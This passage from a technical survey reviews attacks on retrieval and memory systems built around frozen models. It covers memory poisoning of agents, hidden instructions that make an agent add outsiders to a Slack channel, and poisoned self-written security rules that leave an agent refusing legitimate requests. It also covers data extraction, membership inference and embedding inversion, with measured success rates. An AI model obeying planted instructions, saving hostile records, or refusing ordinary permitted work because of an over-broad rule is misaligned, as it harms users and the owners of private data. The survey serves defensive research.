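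An attacker limited to a fixed number of contributions could use only documents against the frozen copy, but would have to choose how to divide them between documents and training pairs against the updating copy. For a known target question, documents seem the better choice. Hu and colleagues changed most of a system's answers with only one planted text per question and no influence over training. The grammar-error backdoor used a fifth of the training pairs and 10,000 passages, but still reached the top five for only 9% to 52% of questions with errors.

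Poisoned training pairs are more useful to an attacker who can't predict users' questions, because a common trigger can affect thousands of questions on any subject. Freezing the encoder would therefore do little to stop an attacker targeting a single Halden advisory, but it would remove one way to reach users whose questions the attacker has never seen.

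## Frozen models with stored records that update themselves

A self-updating store lets a system learn while its weights θ stay frozen. If M is the store, then after each interaction x the system follows a rule such as

if x passes the check, M ← M ∪ {record of x},

and its next answer depends on both θ and the new M. An attacker who can't alter θ can try to get a record into M.

### Face templates

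Face recognition is an example. A network trained in advance turns a photograph into a vector, as an encoder does with text. When the owner enrols, the device stores several of these vectors as a template, and later accepts any face whose vector is within a distance r of the template. Faces change with age, beards and lighting, so some devices add the vectors of accepted photographs to the template. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) cites Apple's Face ID as doing this automatically, while Windows Hello asked for a PIN or password first.

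An impostor's face lies too far from the template to pass. But if the impostor wears a disguise that falls just inside the boundary, the device adds a photograph of the disguised face to the template, which moves the boundary slightly towards the undisguised face. The next disguise can then be weaker. If the device compares each face with the average of its stored vectors, the attack works like the one Kloft and Laskov analysed. When the template starts with ten genuine photographs and the device accepts faces within a distance r of the average, one hostile photograph can move the average by 0.09r, three by 0.25r and ten by 0.67r. If the device uses the nearest stored vector instead, a single hostile photograph makes every face within r of it acceptable.

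Lovisotto and colleagues gave their attacker one photograph of the victim, access to the camera, and full knowledge of the network and the update rule, but not the template. For the disguise, the researchers digitally added glasses with a computed colour pattern to photographs. They tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs and counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photographs without the glasses. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on the FaceNet network.

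| What the system compares a face with | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of stored photographs | 1 | 9 | 77 |
| Average, with more weight on recent photographs | 6 | 55 | 95 |
| Nearest stored photograph | 40 | 93 | 95 |
| Nearest, with more weight on recent photographs | 86 | 97 | 97 |

Giving recent photographs more weight helps a template keep up with a changing face, but also speeds up the attack, as a larger step size does for a running average. Attackers who designed the glasses on a different network did much worse, with a success rate of 5% to 30% after ten attempts, depending on the networks and the method of comparison.

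The owner would notice little, because the system still accepted their face almost as often as before. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard stops updates when a detector rejects too many honest items, so it probably would not have helped.

Lovisotto and colleagues designed a detector that instead flags consecutive updates pointing in nearly the same direction, because hostile photographs all move the template towards the same face. A genuine change, such as a new beard, can also shift several photographs in a row the same way. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector missed hostile updates at the same rate as it flagged genuine ones. For FaceNet, both error rates were 7.7% overall, and 14.3% when the genuine updates showed the owner in glasses or sunglasses.

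At the overall threshold, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second attempt, so early hostile updates were probably easier to recognise than later ones. However, the hostile photographs in this test arrived one after another. A real phone's owner would unlock it many times between an attacker's attempts, which could hide the pattern from a detector that compares only consecutive updates.

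### Memories that agents write

Many AI agents save notes for later sessions. An attacker can add to these notes without direct access to them if the agent reads the attacker's text and saves it. Microsoft has reported real-world attempts to manipulate assistants' memories this way.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides these attacks into three levels. A level 1 attack is a single, openly harmful record, such as a note in the advisory tool saying that Halden's update server has moved to the attacker's address. A level 2 attack spreads the same claim over several harmless-looking notes. One might mention that Halden has two update servers, another might say that the new one is faster, and a third might give its address. The harm appears only when the agent retrieves them together. A level 3 record, such as an instruction to send a copy of every month-end report to an outside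 address, has no effect until a particular task comes up.

The benchmark contains 1,227 cases, which human reviewers checked for realism. In each case, the agent starts with a clean history, and the attacker's text then arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent. A later task tests whether the text has changed the agent's behaviour. Gao and colleagues ran every case with and without the attack on ten models and three kinds of memory store. Without the attack, the models gave the correct response 94.4% of the time. With the attack and no defence, they gave the attacker's intended response 62.6% of the time. This rate ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for the newer GPT-5.

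The next table shows the percentage of responses that matched the attacker's aim under some of the defences.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Rank records from less trusted sources lower | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Reject new records that conflict with trusted ones | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Ask a language model whether to save each record | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
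| Combine source ranking, the conflict check and a filter for unusual records | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Ranking by source worked best against level 2, probably because the agent retrieved only three records per task and losing one fragment can break the attack. The conflict check worked best against level 1, where the harm is visible in the record itself.

The conflict check may also block real news. It gives each new record a score of

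0.45 × word overlap with a trusted record + 0.35 if an address differs + 0.20 if the wording announces a change,

and rejects any record that scores above 0.58. If Halden really did move its update server, a notice with the new address would score 0.55 before counting any shared words, and an overlap of 7% would be enough to reject it. With this check in place, accuracy without an attack was still 93.7%, but those tasks relied on the starting history, which the check admits automatically. The result therefore doesn't show how many legitimate updates the check would reject.

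Gao and colleagues tested the strictest policy, which freezes the store as well as the weights by rejecting every new record, harmful or not. Corruption fell to 3.7%, but the agents correctly completed only 2.2% of the tasks that depended on a legitimate update.

Poisoned records are easier to remove than poison in the weights. When the researchers removed the planted records from the retrieved set, 89% to 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, depending on the level. The researchers already knew which records to remove, but an operator would have to find them first. One of the three kinds of store also writes summaries, so a false claim could survive in a summary after someone deletes the original record.

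### A defence that writes its own rules

Attackers can also use stored records to stop a system from doing legitimate work. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studies SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which protects an agent by writing its own security rules. After each task, a language-model judge reviews what the agent did. If it finds harm, SED writes a rule against that behaviour, saves it and retrieves it for later tasks, without changing any model weights.

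The attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent reads while working in Slack, a workplace messaging program. The instruction tells the agent to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeys. The judge correctly identifies the harm. SED should then write a rule against membership changes requested by untrusted text, but it may write one against all membership changes. The agent would then refuse when its own users ask it to add a colleague.

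Noor and Jiang ran five legitimate membership tasks ten times each with an agent based on the Nemotron model. With a clean version of SED, which had already learned from one ordinary attack, the agent completed all 50. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18 and refused at least one legitimate request in every run. In a second batch, it completed 26 of 50. The poisoning had no effect on unrelated tasks, and the original attack failed in all 60 later trials. Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule.

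This is a failure of availability, meaning that people can't use the system for legitimate work, even though its protection against the attack still functions. The attacker never edits the store. SED learns in its normal way from a real attack, but a single harmful example fits two different rules:

- **Broad rule:** refuse any membership change.
- **Narrow rule:** refuse a membership change if the request comes from untrusted text.

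Both rules block the attack, so only a legitimate membership change can show which is correct. But SED learns only from episodes that its judge labels harmful.

Noor and Jiang tried five direct attacks on SED, and all of them failed. They tried to copy the attacker's instructions into a rule, crowd a useful rule out of the search results, make SED merge its rules into an unsafe one, forge evidence of harm, and split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps. The forged evidence did not fool the judge in any of ten cases. However, the judge sometimes made mistakes without any attacker, such as labelling the addition of an internal colleague as harmful. These mistakes could produce rules that were too strict, but Noor and Jiang did not measure how often.

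The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. In a separate test, each model had eight trials on each of two instructions. Nemotron followed them in 15 of 16 trials and gpt-oss-120b in 13. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Replacing a susceptible agent's frozen model may therefore help an operator more than adding checks to the store.

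Noor and Jiang tested two ways to make the rules narrower. The first shows the rule-writer a matching legitimate request alongside the attack. The second is an update gate that generates eight legitimate requests, then checks whether the proposed rule would refuse them and whether it mentions where a request comes from. If the rule is too broad, SED can rewrite it up to twice. With Nemotron, the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 52% to 82% with the matching example and 88% with the gate. With gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 44% to 72% with the example and 60% with the gate, so neither method was consistently better. The original attack still failed every time. The agent still refused some legitimate requests even when the rule contained the right exception, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

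### Who can write, and what the operator can undo

The three examples differ most in what an attacker must do to cause a write.

| | Face template | Agent memory | Self-written security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger a write | Someone at the camera whose disguise passes | Anyone whose text the agent reads and saves | Anyone whose hidden instruction the agent obeys; a mistaken judge can also cause one |
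| What the system checks | Closeness to the current template | Nothing by default; some systems check each record's content or source | Whether the agent did harm, but not whether the new rule is too broad |
| How long the effect lasts | Until someone removes the photographs, though genuine ones may dilute them | While the agent can retrieve the record, which may do nothing for a long time | The rule stayed in the store, but success recovered to about 60–65% after more harmless tasks |
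| How to remove it | Delete the hostile photographs or enrol again | Delete the record and any summaries based on it | Delete or narrow the rule |

An operator can reverse all these changes without retraining if the system logs what it saved and when. The checks on new items are weak because they run before anyone can see an item's later effect. A photograph may look enough like the owner to pass and still shift the stored template, and a rule can correctly describe an attack but also match ordinary work.

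### Trusting records by their source

A false record often looks no different from a true one, so some systems also track where each record came from (its provenance). *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this defence in a memory system that its author helped build. The attack added 360 plainly worded false statements, about 1.2% of the store, aimed at 120 questions about past conversations. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The system's content filter was good at detecting hidden instructions but rejected none of the 360 statements.

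The system also ranks records by a weighted sum of similarity to the question and trust in the source:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms.

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted record ranks above a trusted one when its lead in similarity exceeds 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. The default weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, set this limit at 0.175. The planted statements repeated the questions' wording and led in similarity by 0.32, so the defence had no significant effect. Changing the weights to w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

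The stronger setting failed when the correct evidence came from an untrusted source. Even without an attack, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, because none of that evidence reached the results. This would be a serious problem for the advisory tool, since almost all the new information it needs comes from outside the company.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would both resist the attack and keep useful untrusted evidence, but the experiment tried only two settings, so this conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement. Karunanidhi proposes instead limiting how many retrieved records can come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this. If the source labels are correct, the limit would also provide the upper bound on planted documents that robust aggregation requires for its guarantee.

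Provenance checks work best when attackers can write only through sources the system already distrusts. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), attacks using planted records succeeded about 80% of the time without a provenance check and almost never with one, because every planted record fell below the trust threshold. The check was less effective when attackers forged a record's origin.

Other systems estimate trust from behaviour, wording or age:

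- **Behaviour:** Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, lowers an agent's trust score when it writes contradictory or suspicious records, and blocks further writes below 0.3. In simulations, honest agents ended at about 0.95 and a constant poisoner at 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations before turning hostile ended at 0.25. Its score took time to fall, so some false records could get through first, and Bhardwaj did not measure how much damage they would do.
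- **Wording:** Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that a confidently worded false statement earned a reliability score of 0.96. Singh therefore used the lower of two scores, one for the wording and one for the source. A flood of false statements then never succeeded, but it always succeeded against simpler systems.
- **Age:** *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a score that falls as a record gets older. This limits the harm from old poison but favours new poison, as extra weight on recent photographs did in the face recognition tests.

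Singh's method also requires the system to track untrusted text through every summary and tool. Singh describes this tracking but did not build it. Without it, an agent can summarise a stranger's claim and save the summary as its own trusted note. The defence in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by basing trust on the platform's own source data, regardless of how the summary is worded, and checking that trust again before the agent acts.

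A correct source label does not always stop an agent from recording one person's views as another's. In *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's agent publishes a post quoting a conversation in which its own user says they prefer a certain tool. Another agent reads the post and saves the preference as its own user's. The post's label correctly identified its publisher and stayed attached throughout the experiment.

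Across five memory systems and six models, agents chose the attacker's tool for 92.4% of requests on average. In a version of the attack designed to steal private data, they chose the tool and gave it the data in 69.6% of requests. In the two memory systems that allowed the comparison, agents chose the attacker's tool only about 9% of the time when records attributed the preference to its real owner.

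## Measurements of leakage from weights, model updates and document stores

A retrieval system can leak private data through the differences between two versions of a model, the weights of a single version, or the store of documents and vectors. Freezing the model prevents leaks through version differences, because there is no later version to compare. Private data already in the weights can still leak. Freezing can also increase the amount of private data in the store, since a frozen model can use new information only if the system retrieves it.

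### Comparing two versions of a model

Suppose the advisory tool includes a small language model that suggests the next word as analysts type. Every month, the team retrains it on the analysts' notes and sends the new version to the analysts' laptops. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can query an old version M and a new version M′ and see the probability each gives to every possible next word. The attacker wants to recover text that only the new version was trained on.

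For a phrase of n words, t₁ to tₙ, they define

differential score = Σ [ M′(tᵢ given t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ given t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ],

which adds up how much the update raised the probability of each word, given the words before it. A relative version divides each increase by the old probability. The table works through an invented phrase from the team's April notes, "Halden patch delayed until June".

| Next word | March probability | April probability | Increase | Increase ÷ March probability |
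|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 |
| patch | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| delayed | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 39 |
| until | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| June | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 13 |
| Total | | | 1.371 | 55.5 |

The April version gives the words of an ordinary phrase, "restart the server after updating", probabilities of 0.01, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Their product is about four times that of the phrase about Halden, so someone with only the April version would come across the ordinary phrase first. But if the March version gave the same probabilities except for 0.29 for "server", the ordinary phrase's differential score would be just 0.01. Common language scores low because both versions give it similar probabilities, so high scores point to what the update added.

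A phrase's differential rank is the number of phrases of the same length with a higher score, so the most exposed phrase has rank 0. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10²⁰ five-word phrases, too many to score, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues built phrases one word at a time and kept only the highest-scoring candidates at each step. This search can miss a phrase that starts with common words, because the phrase may be dropped before its score rises.

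### What the comparison recovered

The researchers added invented five-word phrases, called canaries, to the training data and tried to recover them by comparing the models before and after. The highest possible score for a canary is 5. These are the scores for a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, trained on about 20 million words of Reddit comments:

| Copies of the canary | Canary made of rare words | Canary with a mix of rare and common words |
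|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.83 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 3.91 | 3.04 |
| 500 | 3.96 | 3.92 |

Across three datasets, the search recovered most of the canaries without any hint about their content. In some cases, the canary made up only about one in a million training words.

Real text also leaked. After an update with newsgroup messages about the Middle East, a search starting from the word "Turkey" returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. This phrase occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search with the new model alone did not find it among the top 10,000 results. Phrases that occurred only two or three times were harder to recover. For the three that the researchers tried, the attacker had to know the first three to five words before the search ranked the full phrase near the top. After another update, with messages about ice hockey, many of the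 highest-scoring phrases were about hockey even when they did not appear in any message, so the attacker could learn the subject of the new data without recovering a sentence from it.

The score also depended on how the operator updated the model. For the mixed canary with 50 copies, continuing to train the old model on the new data gave scores of 3.25 to 3.56. Retraining from scratch gave about 3.04 with or without a large amount of ordinary text in the update, so ordinary text did little to hide the private phrase when the model learned both together.

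Training on other data afterwards was much more effective. When the researchers trained the model on a further third of the dataset before letting the attacker see it, the canary's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. This suggests that a team that trains daily would leak less if it released a version once a month instead of every day. However, notes from the last few days before a release would be less protected, because little training would follow them.

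The same comparison can expose data that an operator tries to delete. If someone asks the operator to remove their messages and the operator retrains the model without them, anyone who kept the old version can search for the deleted text by looking for phrases that became less likely.

### The cost of hiding an update

Differential privacy can limit what an update reveals, by restricting how much each training example changes the weights and adding noise. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested it on a small collection of news text with 50 copies of a rare-word canary:

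| Training | Next-word accuracy | Canary's differential score |
|---|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | about 23% | 3.94 |
| ε = 111 | 13.34% | 0.0021 |
| ε = 5 | 11.89% | 0.00045 |

The attack failed, but the models had become so poor that they mostly predicted very common words. The formal guarantee is also weak here. It covers single sentences, but the canary appeared in 50. At ε = 111, it rules out almost nothing, because it allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e¹¹¹.

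An operator could instead try to protect the whole update as a unit, but this conflicts with the reason for updating. If an observer can't distinguish a model trained on the April notes from one that wasn't, the trained model can't be much better at anything the notes would have taught it. Differential privacy can hide a single note among many, but it can't hide what all the notes have in common if the model is to learn it.

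A simpler measure is to show users only the few most likely next words instead of the probabilities of all possible words. This reduced the leakage without making the suggestions worse. It requires the operator to control access to the model, which is difficult once the weights are on a laptop.

These results are from 2020 and cover recurrent networks and one small transformer, so the scores don't predict how much a current language model would leak. But the attack works because subtracting one version of a model from another cancels the knowledge they share, which doesn't depend on the model's size.

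### Memorised text in a frozen generator

An observer has no versions to compare if a generator never changes, but the generator may have memorised private text before its release. Adding retrieved documents to its input could reduce leakage of that text by making the generator rely less on what it memorised. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good and The Bad* using GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model whose training data included the Enron emails, a public collection of about 500,000 messages from the company's employees.

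One test used 5,000 short prompts that invited the model to complete an email address, phone number or web address. A separate test gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 training examples and measured how often its continuation closely resembled the original. The table shows what came from the model's training data.

| Text added before the prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Passages reproduced |
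|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | 211 |
| An instruction to protect private data | 252 | 7 | 203 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 34 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 33 |

Retrieval protected the training data much better than the instruction did, partly because it gave the model other private data to repeat. In the last row, the model also disclosed 20 email addresses and 65 phone numbers from the retrieved emails, which raised the total number of phone numbers disclosed from 27 to 82.

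Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, reached a less reassuring conclusion with newer models. They calculated the probability that a model, given the start of a passage of web text, would produce the exact next 32 tokens. They tested about 50,000 passages, each on its own, with the most relevant document from a collection of 67,655 added, and with the least relevant one added. A passage counted as exposed if the probability was above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in 9 million. At that threshold, an attacker who knows the start of the passage would need about 6 million attempts for an even chance of obtaining those 32 tokens.

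Their published totals and overlaps show how many passages changed status when they added the most relevant document:

| Model | Tokens given | Exposed without document | Exposed with document | Exposed in both | No longer exposed | Newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128 | 659 | 672 | 635 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 65 | 22 | 9 |
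| OLMo-2-7B | 128 | 582 | 592 | 560 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon-7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon-7B | 128 | 571 | 567 | 555 | 16 | 12 |

An attacker who knew 128 tokens of each passage could extract nearly the same passages with or without retrieval. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that added text suppresses more passages than it exposes. This holds for two of the models when the attacker knew 32 tokens, but at 128 tokens, adding the relevant document slightly increased the total number of passages extracted from Llama and OLMo.

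The newly exposed passages show why an audit without retrieval can miss some leaks. In one example, the prompt was the opening of a Keats poem that mentions silence, and the retrieved document discussed a word for people who love silence. The document raised the probability of the poem's next lines from about one in 1.7 billion to one in 6,700. However, the examples include poems and boilerplate, which are not private data, and the test did not check how many of the exposed passages were private.

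The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Zeng and colleagues checked generated text for private details or resemblance to the original, so they mostly detected what a model is likely to produce. Satvaty and colleagues also counted continuations that would appear once in millions of attempts. If retrieval reduced the probability of a memorised passage from 90% to 0.01%, the passage would probably no longer show up in the first test but would still count as exposed in the second. The models and texts also differed, and Zeng and colleagues used two retrieved documents instead of one. The results from Zeng and colleagues are a better guide to what an occasional user might see, while those from Satvaty and colleagues are a better guide to what a persistent attacker with a good starting fragment might extract.

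### Longer conversations

Both studies tested prompts in isolation, but many assistants keep earlier messages in the model's input. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) ran ten-turn conversations with three models trained on the Enron emails. Each conversation opened with the first twelve words of a real message, and the next nine prompts asked for contact details. The system kept the full history in some conversations and cleared it after every turn in others. The retrieved passages came from Wikipedia and contained none of the email addresses or phone numbers the attacker wanted.

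The researchers counted a detail only if it exactly matched one in the emails and did not appear anywhere in the model's input at that turn. The second condition excluded 29% to 53% of all matches across the main experiment, because the opening words often contained real addresses. Without it, details copied from the input would have been counted as memorized.

The next table gives the average number of new details disclosed per conversation.

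| Model | Retrieval | History cleared | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | No | 0.512 | 0.905 |
| GPT-J-6B | Yes | 0.132 | 0.637 |
| Pythia-6.9B | No | 1.682 | 1.765 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Yes | 0.290 | 1.090 |
| Pythia-12B | No | 1.868 | 1.565 |
| Pythia-12B | Yes | 0.328 | 1.162 |

Retrieval reduced disclosure by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the history, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the full history. Keeping one previous turn raised disclosure to about the full-history level, so shortening the history without clearing it would not have helped much.

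Much of the protection came from adding text, whatever its content. With the history cleared, random Wikipedia passages of the same length achieved 91% to 99.5% of the reduction that retrieval achieved. With full history, they achieved 47% to 78%, though these estimates were noisy. Operators therefore can't assume that better retrieval would protect the training data better.

Some of the details may have been guesses. Many Enron addresses combine a first and last name, so a model could construct a real address from a name in the history without having memorized the address. With retrieval and full history, 42% to 54% of the counted addresses could have arisen this way. After removing them, Khaderi and colleagues still found 3.6 to 4.4 times as much disclosure with full history as with none. They tested base models, which lack the later training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and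 refuse some requests, so the counts may differ for a commercial assistant.

When a generator is frozen, what its operator keeps in the input can matter more than whether the system uses retrieval, but neither choice removes anything from the weights.

### Copying documents out of the store

Documents in a retrieval store are easier to extract than text the model memorised in training, because the system puts them into the generator's input. An attacker needs a query that retrieves a private document and wording that makes the generator repeat it. Zeng and colleagues sent 250 such prompts to a system with the Enron emails in its store and GPT-3.5 as its generator, and 116 of the responses repeated at least 20 tokens of the emails exactly.

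*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks, including this one, under the same conditions. The study used four document collections, covering science, medicine, finance and the Enron emails, and 14 language models, six of them in the main comparison. Every attacker had 200 queries and saw only the responses. The main measure is the number of different chunks extracted, divided by the number that 200 queries would extract if every retrieved chunk were new and leaked. A score of 80% doesn't mean that the attacker obtained 80% of the store.

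The table gives this percentage for three of the attacks on the Enron emails, averaged over systems with and without a reranker and a query rewriter. RAG-Thief builds each query from text it has already extracted, and PoR uses keywords to explore the collection.

| Generator | Attack by Zeng and colleagues | RAG-Thief | PoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 72.3 | 44.4 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.5 | 3.3 | 83.2 |
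| o4-mini | 20.7 | 28.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10.4 | 64.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5 | 65.3 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1 | 64.4 | 6.8 |

RAG-Thief extracted 64.4% of the possible maximum from DeepSeek-V3, but a team that tested it with only the attack by Zeng and colleagues would probably conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was safe. Every generator in the table scored above 64% for at least one attack.

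The researchers found that they could approximate the result by multiplying two quantities:

leakage ≈ share of queries that trigger a leak × share of possible chunks retrieved.

For PoR against Gemini-3-flash, this gives 100% × 88.4% = 88.4%, compared with the measured 88.3%. Against DeepSeek-V3, it gives 12% × 75.4% = 9%, compared with 6.8%. PoR retrieved many chunks from both systems, but DeepSeek-V3 seldom repeated them. An operator can therefore reduce leakage by limiting what a user can retrieve or by making the generator less likely to repeat it.

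Models that scored higher on a test of following instructions also tended to leak more often (correlation 0.578, p = 0.039). This corresponds to about a third of the variation between models. The models differed in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that better instruction-following caused the leaks. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, a newer model rejected some false claims that its predecessor had adopted. But if the model that replaces a frozen generator also follows instructions better, it may be more likely to repeat private documents.

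A reranker made little difference to leakage, while rewriting queries helped poorly designed attacks retrieve more. Summarising the documents before passing them to the generator reduced leakage substantially but made the responses less faithful to the documents. In earlier tests by Zeng and colleagues, summaries roughly halved the success of untargeted attacks but sometimes increased the number of personal details disclosed to an attacker who asked for them, probably because a summary written to answer the request keeps those details. A detector that examined queries stopped nearly all the published attacks in LeakDojo, but the researchers evaded it by disguising the requests as ordinary tasks.

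### Five questions about one document

An attacker who already has a document may only want to know whether the system has it too. *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh and colleagues), a membership attack, normally uses about 30 questions per document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by asking broader questions, so that each answer can include several facts.

Their attack, MEntA, begins with a language model writing five questions about different parts of the candidate document. The attacker adds a short summary of the document to each question, which helps the retriever find it if it is there. A second model then splits the system's answers into separate claims and judges whether the document logically supports each one. For each question i, let sᵢ be 1 if the document supports at least one claim in the answer, and let uᵢ be 1 if the system says it doesn't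 know. The membership score is

score = (1/5) Σ (sᵢ − uᵢ).

If the system gives four supported answers and one "I don't know" response, the score is 0.6. With one supported answer and four "I don't know" responses, the score is −0.6. The attacker treats the document as present if the score is above a threshold set in advance using other documents.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 documents inside the store and 1,000 outside it, for each of three collections and four generators. Accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 96.7%. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen document from inside scores higher than one from outside, ranged from 0.757 to 0.991. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of the outside documents, the attack detected 30.6% to 90.6% of those inside.

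These figures come from a test in which half the documents were in the store. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate documents and the store contains only 100 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack wrongly flags 99 documents. It correctly flags about 91 at the best detection rate and 31 at the worst, so between about a quarter and a half of the flagged documents would be in the store. This may be accurate enough to choose which companies to investigate further, but not to prove that a particular document is in the store.

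MEntA had a higher AUC than the other attacks in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its strongest competitor was the attack by Naseh and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues also limited to five questions. Five yes-or-no answers can produce only a few different scores, which probably explains why that attack usually detected nothing at the 1% false-positive rate. The comparison doesn't show which attack is better when an attacker can ask 30 questions.

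The researchers also tested defences that rewrite queries, rerank documents, instruct the generator not to reveal its sources or add noise to its output. With Phi4-14B as the generator, the AUC stayed at about 0.90 under these defences. GPT-4 classified only about 6% of MEntA's questions as an attack. Mirabel, a detector that flags queries unusually similar to one document, caught more but wrongly flagged up to 88.1% of harmless queries. Such false alarms are to be expected in a search tool because a good query often resembles the document it is meant to find.

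A live index may reveal more than a fixed one to someone who repeats the test. If an attacker checks a draft advisory every day and the score suddenly rises, they learn roughly when the company received it. This is similar to comparing model versions, except that the attacker must already have the document rather than recover it.

### Recovering text from stored vectors

An attacker who steals the index doesn't need to ask the system anything. With a stored vector v and access to the encoder E, they can look for

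x̂ = the text x that maximises sim(E(x), v).

An attacker can train a model on many pairs of texts and vectors to guess the text behind a vector. The attacker can then encode the guess, measure how far its vector is from the original vector, and revise the guess repeatedly. Several texts may have nearly the same vector, so even a perfect match between vectors doesn't guarantee that the attacker has recovered the exact text. But a vector of 768 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up 3,072 bytes, while a 30-word note takes up about 200. The vector therefore has more than enough room to distinguish between many similar notes.

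Replacing the encoder would force attackers to adapt their inversion model to the new vectors, but it wouldn't protect vectors they had already stolen.

An operator can change the stored vectors without changing the encoder by applying a secret rotation Q to every document and query vector. Search results stay the same, because a rotation preserves the dot product:

(Qa) · (Qb) = a · b.

Someone who steals the index without Q can't apply an ordinary inversion model directly. But most of the advisory tool's documents are public, and a thief who can match 768 suitable public advisories to their rotated vectors can solve for Q with simple linear algebra, then recover the original vectors of the confidential notes. Storing public and private documents in separate indexes with different rotations would prevent this, unless the thief also knows enough of the private text. Because a rotation is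 not encryption, the index still needs encryption and restricted access.

### Encoders trained on private documents

An encoder that learns from private documents or clicks creates another possible leak. Unlike a language model, it doesn't give probabilities for the next word, so an attacker can't build up a phrase from it in the way that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did. They can, however, test a guess. Training on a question q and a relevant document d tends to raise their similarity relative to other documents, so an observer with two versions of the encoder could calculate

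change = f_new(q, d) − f_old(q, d),

and compare it with the changes for similar pairs that were not in the training data. Suppose the score for a question about Halden and a confidential note rises by 0.9, while comparable pairs rise by an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The rise is four standard deviations above the average, which would be good evidence that the team trained on that pair or something very close to it.

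These numbers are invented, and an operator can't use the results for language models to estimate how large the effect would be in a real encoder. If the encoder learned something general, such as a new product name, the scores of many untrained pairs would rise too, making the test less reliable. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggested that their differential score could serve as a membership test for language models, but left that to future work.

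Training can also keep private data outside the weights, as MURR does with the training triples it retains from each session. If those triples come from users' clicks, the operator has to protect and delete them like any other private record.

### Permissions and deletion

If the encoder and generator are frozen, new confidential notes and clicks do not affect the weights. The system must still store the notes to use them, so the leakage risk moves to the document store. The advantage is that an operator can separate documents by user, which is very hard to do with weights.

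Let D_u be the documents that user u may read. If the system applies permissions before searching, its response is

y = G(q, R(q, D_u)).

A document outside D_u can't affect this response, however the user words the query, so it is protected from extraction and membership attacks through that user's account. This assumes that neither model trained on the document and that users don't share cached responses or stored memories. Keyword search can also weaken the protection, because term statistics calculated over the whole corpus depend slightly on documents the user can't see.

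If a system retrieves documents before checking the user's permissions, it can reveal that relevant confidential documents exist. For example, it may retrieve five documents from the whole corpus, remove three that the user isn't allowed to read, and return only two. A user who expected five can infer that the other three were withheld.

Permissions don't stop someone from copying documents that their account is allowed to read, so a stolen account is still dangerous. Limiting queries slows large-scale copying, since the attacks in LeakDojo used 200 queries, but it does little against MEntA, which needs only five.

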